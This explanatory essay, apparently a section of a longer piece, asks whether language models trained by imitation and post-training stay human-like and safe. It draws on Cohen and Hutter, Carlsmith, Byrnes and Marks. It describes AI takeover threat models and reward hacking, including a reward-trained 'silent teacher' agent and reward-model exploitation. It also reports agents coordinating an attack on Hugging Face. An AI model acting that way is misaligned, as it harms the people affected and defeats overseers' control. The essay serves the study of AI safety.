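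A predictor might also have to predict people more capable than any who have lived so far. Hubinger and colleagues see no reason to expect a pure imitator to exceed the abilities of the people it copies, but they distinguish this from a predictor, whose context might describe a future with more capable people. It would then have to predict what those people would write, though it still couldn't go beyond what some conceivable human could do. The fact that no human has ever controlled humanity is good evidence about people of the past, but weaker evidence about someone in an imagined future.

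The copy must also be accurate in situations that the training data doesn't cover, such as a real chance to take over the world. Language models are often inaccurate even on unfamiliar survey questions, as the digital twins were. But inaccuracy alone isn't very dangerous, because taking control of humanity would require a long series of well-chosen actions against people trying to prevent it. If it took 50 steps, and a random error was the right next step one time in ten, errors alone would complete the plan with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰.

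The errors would have to follow a pattern, as they do when a model continues a text as the wrong character. The models that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on insecure code made such errors but didn't pursue any consistent goal.

Finally, the argument assumes that imitation is the only training objective. Cohen and Hutter say their conclusion doesn't extend to reinforcement learning agents or similar systems that plan over the long term, because developers train those to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. In earlier work with another co-author, they identified plausible conditions under which a sufficiently competent long-term planner would probably cause human extinction. They want regulators to restrict such planners and treat imitators more leniently.

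By that standard, their argument applies much better to base models than to finished products. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe all the leading language models as reinforcement learning agents trained with a penalty for moving away from a purely predictive base model.

### How human-like does a safe AI need to be?

A language model that isn't an accurate copy of anyone might still be safe for another reason. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues this in an essay on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods give AI systems strange, inhuman drives, which will lead to disaster once the systems are powerful enough. Carlsmith thinks the drives may well be strange, but he doubts that this makes disaster nearly certain.

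Carlsmith distinguishes between two things people might want from an AI. One is a ruler they would trust to shape the whole future without accepting correction. Its values would need to be almost exactly right, because it would push them to extremes. The other is an assistant that follows instructions and refuses to "go rogue" (for example, to resist shutdown or seize power). He thinks such an assistant can safely be much less human-like.

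Carlsmith's example is an AI motivated by "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. This AI is safe as long as the two concepts also agree in the dangerous situations it actually meets. Similarly, two honest people may disagree about a far-fetched hypothetical lie, but that alone doesn't mean either will lie when it matters. He also compares refusing to go rogue to recognising cats. An image classifier can identify new photographs reliably even if it works quite differently from human vision and a carefully altered picture can fool it. Producing the most cat-like image possible would require a much more exact concept of a cat.

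In this account, pretraining is useful even if it doesn't produce a faithful imitator. A model learns early what people mean by "honesty" and "harmlessness," so those concepts are more likely to shape its motives later. Evolution couldn't use the concept of genetic fitness to shape human motives, because humans lacked that concept until recently. When Carlsmith wrote the essay, shortly before starting a job at Anthropic, he also thought that the known cases of models deceiving people or resisting shutdown mostly involved goals people could understand. He added that this could change fast.

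The early proposals assumed that an AI would be safe if it resembled a good human. If Carlsmith is right, this resemblance isn't strictly necessary, and he gives a reason it might not be enough. According to the classic argument for AI risk, even a system with perfect human values would take over the world if it could do so easily, to put those values into effect. Carlsmith therefore wants to limit an AI's opportunities as well as shape its motives. An AI that would like more power may still not try to seize it if the attempt would probably fail and would involve acts it is averse to.

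Carlsmith admits that strange motives make an AI's behaviour harder to predict in new situations. An AI that avoids lying might also find a way to gain power without lying. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with alien drives to turn down power. His argument also assumes that an AI's good behaviour in training isn't an act, so it doesn't apply to deceptive alignment.

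### What "existentially safe" leaves out

Cohen and Hutter's claim covers only a system that gains enough control to make everyone defenceless and then causes or allows human extinction. People have started wars, overthrown governments and committed genocide, and a faithful imitator of such a person could attempt any of these.

Even permanent rule over humanity might be in character for an imitator of humans. Readers of the paper objected that no one knows what people would do with total power, because no one has ever had it. Nobody has taken over the world, but that doesn't show that nobody has wanted to. A defender of the paper replied that few rulers would want extinction, since it would leave no one to praise them. The defender also expected many imitators to exist at once, so that none would suddenly gain power over all the others. These are reasonable arguments that extinction and a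 sudden takeover by a single system are unlikely, but they don't rule out a long-lasting tyranny.

An imitator could also contribute to extinction without taking control of anything. Some researchers build the long-term planning agents that Cohen and Hutter consider dangerous. A faithful copy of such a researcher would do the same work, and a million fast copies might finish it years earlier.

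## Are the models in use today still imitators of humans?

Cohen and Hutter's argument covers systems trained only by imitation, but the assistants people use have also gone through post-training. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) surveys the usual methods. Developers fine-tune the model on example answers, which is still imitation, but they also use two methods that are not: training it on people's preferences and rewarding it for answers that a program can check.

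### Demonstrations, ratings and checked answers

Fine-tuning on commissioned demonstrations comes closest to copying a trusted operator. A developer pays people to write good answers to requests like those the finished model will receive, then trains the model with the log loss to predict those answers. The developer chooses the writers, gives them instructions and can discard poor work.

But the people who write example replies for the model aren't quite acting as themselves. A woman answering a medical question writes what she thinks an ideal assistant would say, which may be quite unlike what she would tell a friend. The developer relies more on her idea of a good assistant than on how she herself behaves. Her answers cover only a tiny fraction of possible requests, so for the rest the model depends on what it learned in pretraining.

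Sometimes the demonstrator is another model, as in distillation, where developers train one model on text that a stronger one wrote. DeepSeek trained a small reasoning model this way on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The small model is an imitator, but R1 learned to reason partly through reinforcement learning, so the small model copies habits that no person demonstrated.

To train a model on preferences, developers show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They use many such choices to train a reward model, a network that scores answers. In the common version, if one answer scores 2 points more than another, the network predicts that a person would prefer it 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The resulting model is close to Christiano's approval-directed agent, because it is trained to give answers people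 would approve of, whether or not any of them would have written those answers. The reward model also makes mistakes, and training reinforces an answer that exploits one as much as an answer that deserves the same score.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program judges the model's solutions, so no human judge is needed. The model writes several solutions to a mathematics problem, and the program gives each one a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training then makes the successful solutions more probable and the others less probable. For programming tasks, the program runs the model's code against tests. People choose the problems, but the model writes every solution that training reinforces. A strange method earns the same reward as a familiar one if it produces a correct answer or passes the tests.

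### The KL penalty

Developers often limit how far reinforcement learning can move a model by subtracting a penalty from the reward. Training then maximises

E[R(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where y is an answer, R its reward, π the model in training and π₀ the model before this stage. A larger β makes departures from π₀ more expensive. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible result:

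π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( R(y) / β )

Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The optimal model solves it 6.9% of the time with β = 0.5 and 99.6% of the time with β = 0.1.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule, with the old model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence. On this interpretation, the trained model is still the old predictor, updated on the assumption that the answer is good.

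The penalty averages over what the trained model does, so it is high when the model does things π₀ would almost never do. That seems to be what the early proposals wanted. If π₀ were the trusted operator, the penalty would be infinite for any action she would never take. But π₀ is a language model, which gives some probability to almost everything, so the penalty is almost always finite.

Raising an action's probability from one in a million to near certainty adds ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats, to the model's KL divergence from π₀. Raising it to 50% adds only 6.2. Even a seemingly strict average limit of 0.01 nats per token allows 20 nats over an answer of 2,000 tokens, enough to make certain an action that π₀ would have taken once in 485 million answers. The model can use nearly all of that total on one decision and follow π₀ closely everywhere else.

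### Close to the copy, far from the person

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues show that keeping a model near an imitator doesn't keep it near the person being imitated. Suppose an operator never reveals a client's password. Her imitator hasn't seen enough of her behavior to rule out her doing so, so it gives the act a probability of one in a million. The imitator is a close copy, and the divergence from operator to imitator is 0.000001 nats. Reinforcement learning then produces a model that always reveals the password. Its divergence from the imitator is 13.8 nats, but its divergence from the operator is infinite.

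The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the operator's behaviour and gives shorter ones more weight. Each explanation has a twin that makes the same predictions until some event E happens, and then predicts that the operator will do whatever earns the most reward. If the twin takes 20 more bits to write down (an invented figure), it starts with about a millionth of the original's weight. Data from before E cannot lower the twin's weight relative to the original's, because the two make identical predictions until then. So when E first happens, the imitator must still give the switch to reward-seeking a probability of at least roughly one in a million. An agent trained on the reward can make that switch with a divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats, and then seek reward indefinitely.

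In general, the cost in bits is at most

d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ)

where K is the length of the shortest program that computes something. U is the reward that the agent maximises and E the event. The last term is more technical, and involves the reward v that the agent aims for and the probability ξ that the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant d covers the code for planning. The bound doesn't depend on how long the agent runs or how well the operator would have behaved.

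More demonstrations barely help. As the record gets longer, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

This doesn't contradict Cohen and Hutter's later view that training is unlikely to produce a rule that mixes human and optimal planning. An imitator with no further training would follow such a rule about one time in a million, but training on a reward reinforces whatever behavior increases the reward, and can make this rare behavior common.

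The theorem is about an imitator that nobody can build, and real planning code might take far more than 20 bits. A twin that needed 1,000 extra bits could use up to 693 nats, well over a budget of 20. The result therefore can't be used to predict the budget at which a given language model would go wrong. It does show that a better imitator won't fix the problem, since the theorem's imitator is already ideal.

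Other measures of distance may be worse than KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues also studied a limit on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same event. Under that limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the reward, even if the imitator is perfect. A KL limit at least rules out actions that the imitator would never take.

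### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this with the base model of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The model wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to train an agent to take over the teacher's side. A second program scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and that score was the agent's reward. The researchers gave the agent a fixed KL budget for each 256-token conversation, because with an ordinary penalty the agent either learned nothing or found a rewarding strategy, after which the penalty no longer restrained it.

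With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the program scored each empty reply as neutral, a reliable 0.5. The teacher used much of its budget on its first few silences. Later silences used little, because a base model gives another empty turn a high probability after several in a row. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it moved in the same direction but couldn't stay silent as reliably.

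When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to compare transcripts, it preferred the untrained model's teaching to that of the 20-nat agent 89% of the time, and to that of the 10-nat agent 85% of the time. Empty replies were at least as frequent when the same total divergence budget was spread over a longer conversation, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

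A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. The researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps responding with silence to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the base model but diverged by more than 10 nats from the people who wrote its training text.

The experiment involved one model, one odd reward and a harmless failure. The theorem requires that the strategies earning the most reward are generally simple, and the experiment didn't test this, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to this reward. But it did show an agent using up its allowance on one simple, inhuman habit.

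Cohen and colleagues propose basing the penalty on a model's divergence from the cautious imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed. If its assumptions hold, that imitator never assigns an action a higher probability than the operator does. A model therefore diverges from the imitator at least as much as it diverges from the operator, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the operator. But nobody yet knows how to build a practical version of this imitator.

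Some developers use no penalty at all. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) left it out when they compared six reinforcement learning algorithms in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, because they did not want it to limit learning. They were following two earlier open projects.

### New abilities or better selection?

Yue and colleagues asked whether this kind of training teaches a model anything new. If the training only selects among things the base model could already write, the finished model might still count as an imitator of sorts.

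They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 1%, that chance is 1% for one attempt and 92% for 256. Suppose a base model solves one problem 40% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average success rate for one attempt rises from 21% to 45%, but with 256 attempts the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model solves only the first.

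The same pattern appeared in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, the largest base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

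A base model with many attempts might reach the right answer by luck, so the researchers read its solutions to the hardest problems. On a set of school mathematics questions, the base model had solved 25 that it usually got wrong, and for 24 of them at least one solution used sound reasoning. Base models also gave high probabilities to the trained models' solutions. By contrast, a distilled model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

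*Sparse but Critical* (2026) found much the same at the level of tokens. Even where a trained model differed most from its base model, it usually promoted a token that the base model already ranked among its top candidates. *What Broke & Why* (2026) adds weak support from a much smaller test of 30 problems. A trained Qwen3-14B scored 2.1 points higher than its base model with one attempt per problem, but lower with 64.

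Others disagree. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites ProRL, a 2025 study which argues that longer training lets a model solve some problems that the base model never solved, even with extensive sampling. *KARL* (2026) makes a similar case for agents, which work through many steps. Its trained model scored higher with two attempts than the base model did with sixteen. But this result doesn't rule out selection, because a base model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all sixteen attempts 85% of the time.

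Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gave a reason to doubt ProRL's conclusion in the discussion of his post *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*. If a solution takes 20 correct steps in a row and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will practically never finish (0.1²⁰ = 10⁻²⁰). If training raises the accuracy on each step to 95%, the model finishes 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Byrnes wouldn't call that a new path, because the base model could already take every step.

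It hardly matters for the early safety argument whether he would, because reinforcement learning, like a low sampling temperature, can make a model routinely carry out a long fraud without teaching it any new steps. The total divergence in Byrnes's example is about 40 nats. Yue and colleagues let models write up to 16,384 tokens, and a limit of 0.01 nats per token would allow an answer of that length a total divergence of about 164 nats.

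Whether later training adds new abilities affects how well pretraining predicts what finished models can do. Yue and colleagues tested small open models from early 2025, and suggested that more training, or tasks with many rounds of interaction, might lead to different results. Developers have since pursued both.

### An assistant as a character

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic offer a reason to expect finished assistants to stay human-like. In their persona selection model, post-training selects one of the characters that a network learned to simulate in pretraining. They predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give the reply in it, because they expect training to make the assistant more like that character. They explain emergent misalignment the same way.

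Some of the evidence is behaviour that developers had no reason to reward. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Another was given an unfinished thought about hiding its secret goal, and wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a cliché of stories about AI. These slips make sense if the assistant is a character based on people and fictional AIs.

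Marks and colleagues also cite a study that found a direction in a network's internal activity separating assistant-like characters from others. The direction already existed in the base models, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional people. The predictor also remains after post-training. Given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 treated the words as part of a programming file and continued the file.

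One experiment fits this account less well. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user message that promised a pleasant task if a coin came up heads and a harmful one if it came up tails. The message ended just before the result, and Claude continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Its base model did not favor heads. Post-training on the assistant's replies had changed how the model predicted the user's words, so the assistant's preferences also affected text outside its own replies.

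Marks and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without drawing on any character, as it did in programs that learned chess and Go from scratch. They also describe an intermediate possibility, in which a model trained to keep users talking might learn to switch characters whenever someone loses interest. Each character could be perfectly human-like and have no desire to hold the user's attention, but the system as a whole would behave as if it had that goal.

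If the account is broadly right, a finished assistant is still an imitator, but of a character that developers shaped through descriptions and rewards, and no one can check the copy against an original. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a shorter public version of the account, says that human-like behaviour "appears to be the default". This describes where a model starts and leaves open how much later training could change that behaviour.

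### Does good conduct fade?

Byrnes also credits imitation for the good behaviour of today's models, but he doesn't expect it to last. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026; ASI is artificial superintelligence), he notes that an AI able to build companies or found new sciences can't be choosing its actions at random. He sees only two explanations that work in practice: the AI searches for actions that bring about some goal, or it copies skilled people.

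Byrnes thinks an AI that searches for ways to achieve a goal is ruthless by default. If it values a user's happiness, it may find that drugging the user works best, and a rule against lying can turn into a rule against getting caught. He thinks copying people avoids this problem because most people aren't ruthless. He also thinks language models get nearly all their abilities from copying, and cites Yue and colleagues in support. He has made similar arguments since at least June 2025.

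But Byrnes doesn't think copying can take an AI far beyond what people have already worked out. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. People in that position would invent new sciences, as humanity did. The models would have to keep learning, and they would need a way to choose which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, their errors would build up. They could instead keep what worked, but that would require a measure of success, and Byrnes expects training on that measure to gradually erase what they had learned from people.

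A commenter objected that people in the box would also keep what worked, and their social instincts would stop them from becoming ruthless. The commenter argued that a good enough imitator should do the same, so a model that didn't would be failing to imitate people. Byrnes answered, much like Wyeth's critic, that models can imitate someone before and after a month of study but can't imitate the learning in between, at least not in a way that carries over to new subjects.

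How fast humanlike conduct would fade is also disputed. Byrnes argues that imitation still dominates, partly on the grounds that predicting text teaches a model something at every token, while a right-or-wrong verdict on an entire solution provides at most one bit of information. One reader replied that some bits matter far more than others. Recording which pastry each bakery is known for takes many bits, but changing a model's goals may take very few. The results on emergent misalignment support this reply, since a few thousand examples were enough to change GPT-4o's behaviour on unrelated subjects.

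Byrnes conceded that he couldn't derive a limit on how quickly reinforcement learning erodes good behaviour, and pointed to experience with existing models instead. He found it encouraging that their written reasoning is still mostly readable, since nothing would keep a model transformed by reward writing in ordinary language. Another commenter thought this was weak evidence, because readable reasoning can leave out much of what a network computes. Outsiders don't know how much reinforcement learning the leading models receive. Byrnes first put it at over half of all training computation, then lowered his guess to 20% when someone asked for his source.

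Marks and colleagues share some of his concern. They expect much more post-training to leave more room for behaviour that doesn't come from any character, especially in work unlike anything people do, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor readings. But post-training grew substantially in 2025, and their impression from that single year, which isn't based on measurement, is that their account remained as good a guide to how assistants behave.

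Misbehaviour by a finished system can't show whether it is still an imitator unless we can tell which stage of training caused the misbehaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated a several-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' actions and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the research organisation METR. OpenAI relies heavily on reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models, so the agents' conduct is weak evidence about what a pure imitator would do. It is equally weak evidence that reinforcement learning caused the attack, because people also attack computer systems, and a model could learn to imitate them from the many accounts on the web. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause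 investigations*, METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether the behaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs.
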